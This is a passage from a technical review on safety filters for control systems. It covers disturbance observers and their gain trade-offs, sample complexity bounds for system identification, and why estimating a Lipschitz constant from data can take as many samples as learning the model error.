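The formula ω/l suggests raising l until the margin disappears. Daş and Murray warn that a high gain amplifies sensor noise. In the scalar observer, if each reading of x may be wrong by up to n, the estimate can be wrong by a further 2ln. Half of this comes from the current reading, and the other half from the effect of earlier readings on z. For ω = 0.5 and n = 0.001, the two sources of error add up as follows:

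| Observer gain l | Error from lag, ω/l | Error from noise, 2ln | Total margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.110 |
| 10 | 0.050 | 0.020 | 0.070 |
| 16 | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.063 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.200 | 0.205 |

The best gain is about 16, and no choice of l brings the margin below 0.063. A smaller margin would require a better sensor or an error that changes more slowly.

Sampling also limits l. In a simple digital observer, each update closes a fraction lT of the gap between d̂ and d, where T is the time between updates. If lT exceeds 2, every correction overshoots by more than the original gap and the estimate diverges. At 50 updates per second, l must stay below 100.

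Delay between a command and its effect can make the system unstable. If a motor responds late, the observer treats the missing motion as a change in d, and the filter then corrects for an error that doesn't exist. Alan and colleagues demonstrate this with an unmodelled input delay. In the scalar example, with the filter always active, a standard stability calculation gives a maximum delay of about 0.13 seconds for l = 10 and 0.015 seconds for l = 100. Fikri's guarantee doesn't cover sensor noise or sampling unless the engineer can express them as part of the bounded model error.

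### When the rate depends on the controller

For an outside disturbance such as wind, an engineer can choose ω without considering the controller. Fikri suggests taking it from prior knowledge of the disturbance, from physical limits on how fast it can change, or from tests before operation. This doesn't work so easily when d depends on the state. Its rate of change is then its slope times the velocity:

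dd/dt = d′(x)(u + d).

The velocity includes the input. The filter needs ω to choose u, but ω depends on u.

Cheng and colleagues break this loop by assuming that the state and input stay within bounded sets. They first bound the size of d over the whole state set, then use that to bound the machine's speed, and multiply the speed bound by the Lipschitz constant. If |x| ≤ 1, |u| ≤ 1, d(0) = 0 and L = 0.6, the error is at most 0.6, the speed is at most 1.6, and ω = 0.96. At l = 10 the margin is 0.096. If L is 2, the error bound rises to 2, the speed bound to 3, and ω to 6, because L both raises the speed bound and multiplies it. Most of this is conservatism, because the calculation uses the highest speed anywhere in the set, even though the barrier condition already limits the forward speed to 0.3 at x = 0.7.

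The filter uses ω to keep the state in the bounded set, and ω is valid only while the state stays there. This reasoning is not circular, because ω is valid and the filter works up to any moment when the state might first leave, so the state cannot leave. The safe set must lie within the bounded set for this to hold, as Cheng and colleagues assume. A barrier on position alone does not limit a vehicle's speed, so an engineer would need to bound the speed separately.

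Daş and Murray also rely on bounded sets, and their expression for the rate contains u explicitly. In their second example, a simulated Segway on a 20-degree slope, the model error depends on the input itself. The input responds to the estimate, and the estimate changes faster when l is higher, so ω may grow with l. For example, a motor that delivers 20% less than commanded gives d = −0.2u. In the scalar equations with the filter active, the estimation error then decays at a rate of 0.8l instead of l. The decay slows as the shortfall grows and stops if the motor is completely dead.

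A controller can also limit how fast its input changes. *Disturbance Observer-based Robust Integral Control Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Systems* (Zinage, Chandra and Bakolas, 2023) treats the input as part of the state and lets the filter choose the input's rate of change. A single barrier function can then enforce limits on both the state and the input. The method assumes an outside disturbance with a known maximum size and rate of change, but its structure would also suit errors that depend on the input.

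Fikri avoids the loop by separating the two kinds of error. The observer estimates the outside disturbance, which has a limit on how fast it changes. The state-dependent model error has only a limit on its size, which may grow with the state. This requires no bound on the machine's speed, but the model error contaminates the estimate. Once the estimate settles, its error bound is ω/l plus a term proportional to the size of the model error, and a higher gain reduces only the first term.

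Input limits help keep ω finite, but they can also leave the filter with no safe input. In the example with L = 2, the error could approach 2 near the edge, but full reverse is only −1. Fikri considers the case where several safety conditions share one motor. Each condition sets an upper or lower limit on the torque, so the safe torques form an interval, and comparing its ends shows whether any safe torque exists. In simulation, the filter kept a two-wheeled balancing robot safe under all 16 extreme combinations of model error, but it used up to 1.173 of the 1.18 newton-metres available.

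### Comparison with a learned model

Cheng and colleagues compared their observer with a Gaussian process that learns d from data. In both cases a filter protected a reinforcement learning agent, a program that improves its control policy by trial and error. In the first task, a simulated wheeled robot had to avoid obstacles on slippery ground. With the observer, the robot broke no safety limits in 200 training episodes, and the agent learned the task within 60 episodes. With the Gaussian process, the violation rate was 12% over the first 50 episodes and fell to zero only in the last 50. The agent also needed at least 90 episodes to find an equally good policy.

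The second task was a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, that had to follow a path inside a circle. The violation rates during training were:

| Filter | Episodes 1–500 | 501–1,000 | 1,001–1,500 | 1,501–2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | 15.8% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Gaussian process | 91.4% | 79.6% | 59.8% | 40.4% |
| Gaussian process, pre-trained agent | 30.8% | 22.8% | 20.0% | 7.8% |

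The observer's estimation error was below 5% from the start. The Gaussian process was still less accurate after 600,000 steps and took at least about three times as long to compute.

The comparison overstates the advantage of observers in general. Cheng and colleagues note that the Gaussian process method they copied calculates its safety margin incorrectly and can make it too small, especially with little data. They mention a more rigorous method but didn't test it. The observer also started with assumed limits on d that the Gaussian process lacked. The episode counts measure how long the agent took to learn its task, not how many measurements were needed to learn d.

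The theory allows no violations, yet the observer had some on the quadrotor. This may be because Cheng and colleagues chose a barrier function for a drone with no model error and no limits on thrust. With model error and thrust limits, there may be states where no available thrust satisfies the condition. The guarantee then no longer holds, even if the estimate of d is accurate.

### Sudden changes

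If a drone drops its payload, d jumps and no finite ω is valid at that moment. The observer can recover because its error bound restarts from a larger value. In the scalar example, a jump of 0.5 raises the possible error from 0.05 to 0.55, and it falls back below 0.1 after 0.23 seconds. If we treat the jump as a new start, the theorem by Alan and colleagues shows that the system stays safe as long as h is at least 0.5/9, or about 0.056, when the jump happens. An engineer who knows the largest possible jump can therefore reserve enough distance for it, provided the system has time to recover between jumps.

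*Disturbance rejection control barrier functions* (2025) drops the rate assumption. It allows disturbances that are not differentiable and requires only that their size has some limit, which may be unknown.

*LBA-CBF* (AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the observer with a large collection of candidate models that have different values for quantities such as wind and payload. At every step, the method measures how well each candidate predicted the movements in a short recent window. It keeps the best one, or all those within a chosen tolerance of the best, and the filter enforces the barrier condition for every model it keeps. When the wind or payload changes, data from before the change stop affecting the ranking once the window has passed. A shorter window reacts faster but is more sensitive to noise, like a higher observer gain.

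Their guarantee replaces ω with three conditions that must hold at every step: the collection contains a model that predicts the barrier at least as cautiously as the true dynamics, the tolerance is wide enough to keep that model, and a safe input exists. The tolerance needed to keep that model is unknown in advance, so they choose it by experiment. Keeping every model always meets the tolerance condition, but then the filter guards against every candidate and gains nothing from the data.

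In simulation, a quadrotor had to fly between obstacles while the wind reversed abruptly three times and an unknown payload added 30% to its mass. With 11,341 candidates and a 0.1-second window, the method of AL-Sunni and colleagues brought the quadrotor safely to its goal from all 26 starting points. An observer-based filter did so from 62% of them, and an adaptive filter that estimates parameters did so from 88%. With a filter designed for the worst case, the quadrotor never hit an obstacle, but it flew out of the arena and never reached the goal.

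The difference in modelling probably explains much of the gap between the two methods. The observer represented all errors as an added force, whereas the candidate models included the payload's effect on how strongly the rotors accelerate the drone. The collisions with the observer also came after the filter had found no safe input and passed on the original command. The result doesn't show that observers are too slow for sudden changes, because the one tested could absorb about 96% of a jump in 0.1 seconds, the length of the competing method's window.

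Tests on a small real quadrotor used 250,000 candidates. In eight flights past an obstacle with a fan blowing towards it, the drone stayed in the safe set every time. With a filter that used a fixed model, it left the set in six of eight flights. The drone also stayed safe while carrying a swinging payload, and AL-Sunni and colleagues then cut the rope in flight to test an abrupt change. They did not test an observer on hardware.

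Choosing among candidate models is a form of system identification. It can work with a few measurements because the engineer has already specified which quantities may change and over what range. An observer doesn't need these specifications because it estimates only the current error, whatever the cause.

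## How many samples does system identification need?

The number of samples needed depends mostly on what the engineer already knows about the missing dynamics. If the engineer knows they are linear, it grows roughly in proportion to the number of states and inputs. If the engineer knows only a Lipschitz constant, it grows exponentially with the number of variables.

### Least squares on a linear system

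Take a system with n states and m inputs,

x⁺ = Ax + Bu + w,

where A and B are unknown and w is random noise with standard deviation σ in each state. Least squares picks the matrices that minimise the sum of squared differences between the predicted and observed next states. With one state and no input, the system is x⁺ = ax + w and the estimate is

â = Σx⁺x / Σx² = a + Σwx / Σx².

The last term is the estimation error. The noise is positive about as often as it is negative, so the products wx partly cancel, and their sum is typically about σ√(Σx²). After T samples the error is therefore about σ/(s√T), where s is the typical (root-mean-square) size of the state. In the general case, each row of the matrices has n + m unknown entries, each with an error of about this size. Their squares add up, so the overall error is roughly

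(σ/s)√((n + m)/T).

Here s is the size of the data in the direction where they vary least. Persistent excitation keeps s above zero. *Achieving Õ(1/ε) Sample Complexity for Bilinear Systems Identification under Bounded Noises* (Yi, Lu and Yu, 2026) defines persistent excitation as a positive lower limit on the average squared size of the data, in every direction and over every time window of some fixed length. A feedback controller can violate this condition. For example, if the input is always u = −0.7x, we can estimate a − 0.7b from the data, but not a and b separately.

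Chakrabarty and colleagues simulated a system with 20 states, ten inputs and a known B, so each row of A has 20 unknown entries. If the noise is as large as the excitation, estimating A to within 0.1 takes about 20/0.1² = 2,000 samples, ignoring constant factors. Subtracting the nominal matrix A₀ first doesn't reduce this number, because A − A₀ has just as many unknown entries and the noise is the same. Without noise, 20 linearly independent states would determine all 400 entries exactly.

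### Upper and lower bounds

Jedra and Proutiere (2020), in *Finite-time Identification of Stable Linear Systems*, turn the rough formula into a guarantee for a stable system without inputs. With the noise scaled to σ = 1, least squares estimates A to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

T ≥ c · max(1/ε², J²) · (n + log(1/δ)).

The constant c is the same for every system with the same type of noise. J is the sum of the sizes of all the powers of A, which measures how long a disturbance persists. For a one-state system with a = 0.9, J is 10, so it no longer affects the bound once ε is below 0.1. With 20 states, reducing the failure probability from 5% to 0.1% raises the bound by only about 17%. The survey *Statistical Learning Theory for Control* (2022) notes that the same analysis covers systems with white-noise inputs.

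A lower bound limits what any method can achieve. Jedra and Proutiere (2019), in *Sample Complexity Lower Bounds for Linear System Identification*, compare the true system with an alternative whose matrix differs by 2ε. No estimate can be strictly within ε of both, so the data must show which system produced them. The hardest alternative to rule out differs from the truth in the direction that the state visits least. For a system without inputs, this gives

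λ(T) ≥ log(1/(2.4δ)) / (2ε²),

where λ(T) is the total expected squared size of the state over the run, measured in its least-visited direction. The bound depends only on A, ε and δ, and holds for stable and unstable systems. It applies to methods that also work for systems close to the true one, which excludes a "method" that always outputs the right matrix by luck. When the system has inputs, the bound also depends on which inputs the experimenter chooses.

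For one state, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives these minimum run lengths:

| True value of a | Minimum number of observations |
|---|---|
| 0 | 108 |
| 0.9 | 26 |
| 1 | 16 |

Systems closer to instability need fewer observations because each disturbance persists longer and moves the state further, which makes the signal larger relative to the noise. *Long-Context Linear System Identification* (2024) discusses this effect under the name "learning without mixing". The effect is surprising because successive states are strongly correlated, so each one might seem to add little information. *Finite Time Identification in Unstable Linear Systems* (2017) finds that the number of observations needed shows the usual 1/ε² growth for unstable systems too, except in rare special cases.

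The 2019 lower bound has no term for the number of states, n, whereas the upper bound has n + log(1/δ). Ito and Proutiere (2026), in *Optimal Centered Active Excitation in Linear System Identification*, prove a lower bound that includes n for any stable A, even when the experimenter adapts the random inputs during the run. This largely settles whether the n term is necessary at very high accuracy. For a single state with a = 0.9, the theorem applies only to errors below about 0.0004.

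Ito and Proutiere also show how to choose the inputs. Their algorithm starts with random inputs of equal strength in every direction and makes a first estimate of A. It then uses that estimate to calculate which random inputs would most increase the state's variation in its weakest direction. When ε and δ are small, the number of samples the algorithm needs matches their lower bound up to a constant factor. In a one-state system, random inputs that contribute three times the variance of the noise reduce the required number of samples to about a quarter. That number still grows as 1/ε², so halving the error takes four times as many samples.

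### When the noise has known limits

Some recent results improve on 1/ε² by assuming that the noise never exceeds a known limit. Zeng, Yu and Ozay (2025) prove in *System Identification Under Bounded Noise* that the best possible error then shrinks as 1/T. Least squares still achieves only 1/√T, but two modified versions of it reach 1/T.

To see why, suppose an engineer repeatedly measures a constant error d, with noise spread evenly between −1 and 1. A reading y means that d lies between y − 1 and y + 1, and each new reading can rule out more values. After about 200 readings, the remaining interval is typically 0.02 wide, or 0.01 either side of its midpoint. Averaging would take about 3,300 readings to reach a standard error of 0.01. The interval is also certain to contain d, whereas the average could by chance be off by more than 0.01.

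Yi and colleagues extend set-membership identification, which Lipschitz interpolation also uses, to bilinear systems, in which the input multiplies the state. They prove that the number of samples needed to reach error ε grows as 1/ε, up to logarithmic factors. In their simulations, the set of possible parameters was smaller than the confidence regions they calculated from least squares. However, the bound also grows as n^3.5 m^5 for n states and m inputs. With four states and two inputs, this factor is 4,096, although the system has only 48 unknown coefficients. The theoretical advantage over least squares may therefore appear only at high accuracy.

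The assumed noise limit also has to be right. In the example with a constant, an engineer who assumes a limit of 1.1 when the true limit is 1 never gets an interval narrower than 0.2, however many readings they take. If the assumed limit is too low, the method can rule out the true value. As with Lipschitz interpolation, the fast rate requires noise that often comes close to its limits.

### Coarse models for robust control

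A controller may not need every coefficient of the true system. *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Robust Control from Coarse-Grained Identification* (Tu, Boczar and colleagues, 2017) studies how accurate a model has to be for robust control. It uses a finite impulse response model, which lists the outputs at successive time steps after a single unit pulse. The response of a stable system fades, so the model keeps only the first r values. The engineer then designs a controller that works for the estimated model plus any error with gain up to ε. This method combines identifying a rough model from data with bounding the gain of its error.

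The error comes from dropping the tail of the response and from noise in the estimated values. If the response is 0.8^k after k steps, the tail after the first 21 values has a gain of less than 0.05. The effect of the noise depends on which inputs the machine allows. If each experiment has a limit on total input energy, the best input is a single pulse, which gives one noisy reading of each coefficient. The r reading errors can combine at some frequency, so the number of experiments has to grow as r/ε². If the limit is on the input's amplitude instead, the engineer can apply full-strength sine and cosine waves throughout each experiment. These put in more energy, and the number of experiments grows only as 1/ε².

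Each experiment lasts 2r steps. With r = 21, ε = 0.1 and a noise level of 1, identification takes about 88,000 time steps under the energy limit and about 4,200 under the amplitude limit, ignoring constants and logarithms. Tu and colleagues prove that no method can improve on these rates by more than a constant factor when the inputs are fixed in advance. They also compare the size of their model with that of an earlier type. If disturbances decay by a factor ρ per step, their model needs about 1/(1 − ρ) coefficients, while the earlier type grows as 1/(1 − ρ)². For ρ = 0.99, that is 100 against 10,000, again ignoring logarithms.

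One analysis assumes a stable system with one input and one output that the engineer can restart for each experiment. Sarkar, Rakhlin and Dahleh (2019), in *Nonparametric Finite Time LTI System Identification*, use a single run and choose the model's size from the data, without needing to know how many states the system has. In one of their examples, a two-state model approximates a system with more than 20 states well, so estimating the full system would waste data. *Finite-Time Markov-Parameter Identification of LTI Systems Using Non-Causal FIR Models* (2026) proposes a way to identify the impulse response of both stable and unstable systems.

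### Nonlinear errors

Now suppose that the engineer knows only that the error d is Lipschitz, with L = 1, and wants to know its value to within ε everywhere. Let p be the number of state and input variables it depends on, each with a range of 1. The error can change by about ε over a distance of ε, so the engineer has to divide the range into cells about ε wide, which makes ε^(−p) cells. Averaging out the noise takes about 1/ε² samples in each one. The total is about

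ε^(−p) × ε^(−2) = ε^(−(p+2)).

No method can do much better in the worst case, because the error could have a separate small bump in any cell, and only samples from that cell would reveal it. This matches the Gaussian process rate that Huang and colleagues cite. Their own rate for noise that often comes close to known limits saves one factor of 1/ε, as in the linear case. For ε = 0.1, constants and logarithms aside, the counts are:

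| Variables p | No noise | Noise that often reaches known limits | Ordinary random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 100,000,000 |

At 100 samples per second, a thousand samples take ten seconds, a million take almost three hours, and a hundred million take more than 11 days. These figures also assume that the machine visits every cell equally often. By comparison, learning a linear error in four variables takes about 4/ε² = 400 samples.

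Extra knowledge about the error can reduce these numbers a lot. For example, an engineer may know which functions, called features, make up the error but not their proportions. Air resistance may be known to grow with the square of speed, with an unknown coefficient. Five well-excited features need about 5/ε² = 500 samples, regardless of the number of variables. *Finite-sample bounds for multi-output system identification* (2026) bounds the prediction error for a known nominal model plus such features. The bound holds for every state and input at once, so a safety filter could use it as its margin. Unlike some earlier bounds of this kind, it also covers parameters that appear in several equations, such as a payload mass that affects a drone's acceleration in every direction. The guarantee fails if the model leaves out a feature that matters.

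Sparsity means the error depends on only a few of the variables. The unknown term in Chakrabarty and colleagues' pendulum depends on the angle but not the speed, so p is 1 rather than 2. An engineer who doesn't know which variables matter needs some more data to find out.

Smoothness reduces the number of samples needed because a polynomial can approximate a smooth function over a wider cell. If the error has ν bounded derivatives, the cells can be about ε^(1/ν) wide, and the total falls to ε^(−(2+p/ν)). With four variables, the total falls from a million samples to 10,000 if the error has two bounded derivatives, and to 1,000 if it has four. The constants may be larger, though, and a bound on the fourth derivative is harder to justify from physics than a bound on the slope.

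### Collecting the data safely

All of these counts assume that the engineer can collect data wherever it is most useful, but a safety constraint rules out some of those places. It can also make each sample less informative, because the least-squares error depends on σ/s. If the constraint halves the typical state size s, reaching the same accuracy takes four times as many samples.

*Safely Learning Dynamical Systems* (Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2023) studies how to choose safe starting states. The engineer begins with a set of possible dynamics and a safe region. A starting state is allowed only if the system would stay in the region for a chosen number of steps under every candidate in the set. Each observed trajectory rules out some candidates, which can allow more starting states.

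For example, suppose x⁺ = ax, the safe region is |x| ≤ 1, and a is between −2 and 2. Starting at x = 0.5 is safe for one step, because the next state is at most 1 in size. If the next state is 0.4, then a = 0.8 and every state in the region is a safe start. But if a could be any number, the only safe start would be x = 0, and the system would stay there whatever a is, so measuring it would give no information about a. Safe identification therefore needs some bound on the dynamics before the first measurement.

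For a linear system with n states, no inputs and exact measurements, Ahmadi and colleagues find that learning safely doesn't have to take more measurements. If the system must stay safe for one step, their algorithm either recovers the system matrix A from at most n trajectories or proves that safe learning is impossible. For two steps, half as many trajectories are usually enough, because each one contains two transitions. If the system must stay safe forever, one trajectory is usually enough, provided that every candidate for A is stable. The paper extends some of the safe-set calculations to sparse and low-rank matrices, noisy measurements and nonlinear systems, but these trajectory counts apply only to exact data.

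*Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) starts from a known safe control instead of a set of possible dynamics. Its method runs a control several times to estimate how the distribution of the state changes over time, the probability that the system stays safe, and the probability that it ends where the engineer can reset it. It then picks the control it is most uncertain about among those it can already certify as safe and resettable. The set of certified controls grows until the remaining uncertainty is below a threshold η. The certificates depend on an assumed limit on how complex the safety and reset probabilities can be as functions of the control and time. They also apply to each moment separately, so the chance of leaving the safe region at some point during a run can be higher than the limit certified for each moment.

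The number of samples depends heavily on how smooth the dynamics are. If the dynamics have enough derivatives, the method tries at most about η^(−3) controls, and the theorem requires up to about η^(−9) runs of each. With η = 0.1, this means up to 1,000 controls and up to a billion runs of each, ignoring constants. As the dynamics become smoother, these numbers approach 100 controls and 100 runs of each.

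Brogat-Motte and colleagues used far fewer runs in their simulated test than the worst-case figure. A vehicle moved in two dimensions with a turbulent area in its path, and the method tried 1,000 controls, estimating probabilities from 200 simulated paths. The researchers then tested the learned safety probabilities on randomly chosen controls. The mean squared error was 0.002 without a safety requirement during learning. It rose to 0.70, which is very large for a quantity between 0 and 1, when the method had to keep the safety probability at 90% or more. With that requirement, the method explored only a small part of the control space, and its estimates tend towards zero far from the data, so it probably rejected many safe controls that it had never been able to test.

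## Does estimating the bound take fewer samples than identifying the system?

Learning a Lipschitz model error in four variables to within 0.1 can take a million noisy samples. The Lipschitz constant L is a single number, so it seems estimating it should take far fewer. The estimate also doesn't have to be very accurate, because the semidefinite design of Chakrabarty and colleagues works with any overestimate of L for which it still has a solution. A value twice the true one may be good enough. *Minimax Lower Bounds for H∞-Norm Estimation* (Tu, Boczar and Recht, 2018) describes the same expectation among researchers who estimate the gain of a linear system directly, without fitting a model.

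In the worst case, estimating L can take as many measurements as learning the error itself, and sometimes many more. L depends on the steepest part of the error, and an engineer who doesn't know where that is has to look almost everywhere. Whether fewer measurements are enough depends on how accurate the bound has to be and on what the engineer knows beforehand.

### Slopes between pairs of measurements

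The usual estimator is the largest slope between any two measurements:

L̂ = the largest value of |d(xⱼ) − d(xₖ)| / ‖xⱼ − xₖ‖ over all pairs j, k.

Fifty measurements give 1,225 pairs. With exact data, L̂ never exceeds L, because the slope between two points is an average of the slopes along the line that joins them. For 1.5 sin(q), where L is 1.5, measurements at −1 and 1 give a slope of 1.26, and measurements at −0.5 and 0.5 give 1.44. With several variables, the slope also depends on the pair's direction, and a pair at 60 degrees to the direction of steepest change gives only about half the true value. As measurements fill the region, L̂ rises towards L.

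Strongin's 1973 version of the estimator multiplies the largest observed slope by a safety factor (Huang, 2023, *On the Theory of Lipschitz Continuous Machine Learning*). A factor of 1.5 is enough only if the largest observed slope is at least two thirds of L, which an engineer can't check from the data. Chakrabarty and colleagues avoid safety factors because they are known to fail for some functions.

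Their own method treats the slopes as random draws from a distribution whose upper end is L. It fits a smooth density curve to the slopes and takes the largest slope at which the curve is above a small threshold. The smoothing extends the curve slightly past the largest observed slope, so the estimate can exceed L. In tests on five functions of one variable, the average estimate from 100 samples was 2% to 7% above the true constant with a threshold of 0.01. With 500 samples, the excess was below 4%. These are good results, but 100 random samples leave only small gaps in one dimension and would leave large gaps in six.

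Sensor noise can push the plain estimator in the other direction. Suppose the true slope is 0.6 and each reading may be wrong by up to 0.01. Two readings 0.02 apart should differ by 0.012, but they can differ by 0.032, which gives a slope of 1.6. At a distance of 0.002, the slope can come out above 10. Jin, Khajenejad and Yong (2020), in *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction*, correct each slope for the worst possible noise:

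(|change in reading| − 2e) / (distance + 2s).

Here e is the limit on the error in each reading, s is the limit on the error in each recorded state, and negative results count as zero. The corrected slope can't exceed L as long as e covers every source of noise. Jin and colleagues subtract only the sensor noise, but their model also includes a random disturbance to the motion. To guarantee an underestimate, e would also have to include the limit on that disturbance.

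The correction makes close pairs much less useful. In the example, two readings 0.02 apart may give a corrected slope of zero, whereas two readings 0.2 apart give a value between 0.4 and 0.6. But a distant pair averages the slope over a longer stretch and can miss a short steep part. Finding such a part in noisy data therefore requires many readings close together, so that the noise averages out.

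### Why data alone cannot give an upper bound

Suppose an engineer measures the floor's effect on the trolley every ten centimetres, and every reading is exactly 0.3 metres per second. The floor may be uniform, in which case L is zero. Or it may have a ridge two centimetres wide between two readings, where the effect rises to 0.4 and falls back, in which case L is 10 per second. If the ridge is only two millimetres wide, L is 100. All three floors produce the same data, and a narrower ridge would make L even larger. Measuring every centimetre would rule out the wider ridge but not the narrower one. No finite set of measurements can give an upper bound on L unless the engineer assumes something else about the error.

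Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, makes the same point about noisy simulations. Without sampling every point, one can't bound L from above, but can calculate a lower confidence bound. This is the smallest Lipschitz constant a function can have and still fit the readings to within a chosen level of noise. At 95% confidence, the true constant is at least this large with a probability of at least 95%. Keslin proves that the value converges to L as the number of randomly placed points grows, and suggests lowering the confidence level so that the value overestimates L more often. This still doesn't make it an upper bound. At 10% confidence, the value is guaranteed to be at or below L at least 10% of the time, but there is no guarantee about how often it is at or above L.

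A similar problem arises with linear errors, which have no narrow ridges. Suppose the error is Ex, where E is an unknown 20-by-20 matrix, and the engineer has measured it exactly in 19 independent directions. E could still map the remaining direction to a vector of any length, so L could be arbitrarily large. A measurement in that direction determines both L and all 400 entries of E. Without noise or prior knowledge, bounding L therefore takes the same number of samples as identifying E.

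For nonlinear errors, the usual extra assumption is a limit K on the second derivative, which is the rate at which the slope changes. This limit rules out a narrow ridge, which needs a sudden change of slope. An engineer who knows L can learn the error from data, but learning L from data requires knowing K or something like it. Estimating K would in turn require a limit on the third derivative, so at some point the engineer has to assume a limit instead of measuring it.

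### An example with one variable

Suppose the error depends on one variable between 0 and 1, its second derivative never exceeds K = 4 in size, and the engineer takes exact measurements at a regular spacing h. Joining neighbouring measurements with straight lines gives an estimate of the error function that is off by at most Kh²/8. The gap reaches this limit halfway between two measurements when the function is a parabola whose second derivative has size K.

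The steepest of these lines gives the slope estimate L̂. The slope at any point differs from the average slope over its interval by at most Kh/2, so

L̂ ≤ L ≤ L̂ + Kh/2.

The right-hand side is a safe bound, because it is never below L and exceeds it by at most Kh/2. The number of measurements affects the two errors differently:

| Measurements | Spacing h | Largest error in the function | Largest excess in the slope bound |
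|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1/4 | 0.031 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 1/8 | 0.008 | 0.25 |
| 21 | 1/20 | 0.001 | 0.10 |

Learning the function to within 0.01 takes nine points, since eight could leave an error of just over 0.01. Getting a slope bound that is at most 0.5 too high takes five. If the true L is 1, that bound is at most 1.5, which may be accurate enough for a controller. Getting a bound that is at most 0.1 too high takes 21 points, more than twice the nine needed to learn the function.

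A better formula wouldn't help with equally spaced points. If every reading is zero, the function could be zero everywhere or a wave of parabolas that crosses zero at each measurement. The wave's largest slope is Kh/2, so any safe bound has to be at least that large, even if L is zero.

Halving the spacing divides the function's error by four but the slope's error only by two. This is why the slope is cheaper to estimate roughly and more expensive to estimate accurately. If the function has to be accurate to ε and the slope bound to η, the two need the same spacing when

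η = √(2Kε).

With K = 4 and ε = 0.01, this is about 0.28. Estimating a looser slope bound takes fewer measurements than estimating the function, and estimating a tighter one takes more.

These differences grow with the number of variables. In four dimensions, a grid with five points per axis has 625 points, one with nine per axis has 6,561, and one with 21 per axis has 194,481. The exact errors also depend on the number of variables, but the pattern is the same.

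### How the number of samples grows with the number of variables

Chakrabarty and colleagues prove a result for n samples placed uniformly at random. Let the error have q variables and a continuous second derivative. Then for any small enough δ, the probability that some pair of samples has a slope of at least

(1 − δ)L − C₀δ

is at least 1 − 3exp(−nκδ^(2q−1)). The constant κ depends on q, and C₀ depends on how strongly the error curves.

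The exponent comes from the shape of the region the samples have to hit. Near the steepest point, a pair gives almost the full slope if one sample lies in a narrow cone pointing uphill and the other in a matching cone pointing downhill. Each cone has length δ and a width of about δ times its length, so its volume is proportional to δ^q × δ^(q−1), or δ^(2q−1). The q − 1 in the exponent in the last line of the published proof is a misprint, since the volume calculation gives 2q − 1.

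For a failure probability of 5%, the theorem requires n = 4.1/(κδ^(2q−1)) samples. With δ = 0.1 and κ = 1, this is 41 samples for one variable, 4,100 for two and 41 million for four. Each extra variable multiplies the number by 100.

This result shows only that the largest slope comes close to L from below, although Chakrabarty and colleagues introduce it as a result on overestimating L. An engineer who knew C₀ and κ could get an upper bound by adding the possible shortfall to the largest slope, but that again requires knowing something about the curvature before taking any measurements.

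The theorem gives a sufficient number of random samples, so it also doesn't prove that estimating L is hard. A regular grid would need far fewer. Proving that every method needs many samples requires a lower bound. *On the Sample Complexity of Lipschitz Constant Estimation* (Huang, Roberts and Calliess, 2023) proves one for exact data and another for noisy data. According to Huang's thesis, which includes this work, the required number of samples grows at least exponentially with the number of variables, whether the data are exact or have Gaussian noise. The noisy result applies to a slightly modified version of the problem.

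The growth again comes from small bumps that could be in any cell. Suppose the error has the same slope everywhere except for one possible bump of width h. If the second derivative is at most K, the bump can raise the largest slope by about Kh. To find L to within η, the engineer has to check every cell of width η/K, and there are (K/η)^q of them. Using earlier measurements to choose later ones doesn't help in the worst case, because measurements outside the bump's cell give the same results whether or not the bump exists.

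Noise makes the slope much harder to estimate. The bump is only about Kh² high, or η²/K, so with noise of standard deviation σ, detecting it takes about σ²K²/η⁴ samples in each cell. The total number of samples grows as η^(−(q+4)), compared with ε^(−(2+q/2)) for learning the function's value to within ε.

These exponents match the rates that Stone derived in 1982 for estimating functions and their derivatives from noisy data. For a function of q variables with ν bounded derivatives, the best possible error in its value shrinks as N^(−ν/(2ν+q)), where N is the number of samples. The error in its first derivatives shrinks more slowly, as N^(−(ν−1)/(2ν+q)). With ν = 2 and one variable, reducing the error to a tenth takes about 300 times as many samples for the value and 100,000 times as many for the slope.

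The table shows the approximate totals when K and σ are both 1, ignoring constants and logarithms:

| Variables q | Value to 0.1, exact data | Slope to 0.1, exact data | Value to 0.1, noisy data | Slope to 0.1, noisy data | Slope to 0.5, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 300 | 100,000 | 30 |
| 2 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1 million | 60 |
| 4 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 million | 260 |
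| 6 | 1,000 | 1 million | 100,000 | 10 billion | 1,000 |

The last column suggests that estimating a rough bound can still take far fewer samples than learning the error's value, about a hundredth as many with six variables. But the missing constants matter most at such low accuracy, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

Huang and colleagues also propose an estimator that matches their lower bounds for exact data and for Gaussian noise. It divides the range into cells, fits a linear function in each by least squares, and takes the steepest one. Its computing time grows in proportion to the number of samples, while the time needed to compare every pair of samples grows with the square of that number. A million samples form about 500 billion pairs. In their tests, the pairwise methods needed slightly fewer samples, but the new method took less computing time on every test function.

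Together, the linear functions fitted in the cells are a rough model of the error. An engineer who uses this method identifies the system piece by piece, then keeps only the steepest slope.

### Estimating the gain of a linear system

Tu and colleagues find a similar result for estimating the gain, which is the largest factor by which a system amplifies any input. Their system has a finite impulse response with r coefficients. In each of N experiments, the engineer chooses an input signal of size at most M and records the output, with random noise of standard deviation σ in each reading.

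Suppose first that the inputs don't depend on earlier results, which is called passive sampling. Tu and colleagues prove that, for any such method, there is a system for which the expected error in the gain is at least a constant times

(σ/M)√(r log r / N).

The proof assumes that the inputs excite all r coefficients and that N is large enough. An engineer can achieve the same rate by applying a single pulse in every experiment and fitting the whole model. So in the worst case, estimating the gain takes as many experiments as identifying all r coefficients, up to a constant factor.

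With active sampling, the engineer can choose each input after seeing the earlier outputs. The lower bound then becomes

(σ/M)√(r/N),

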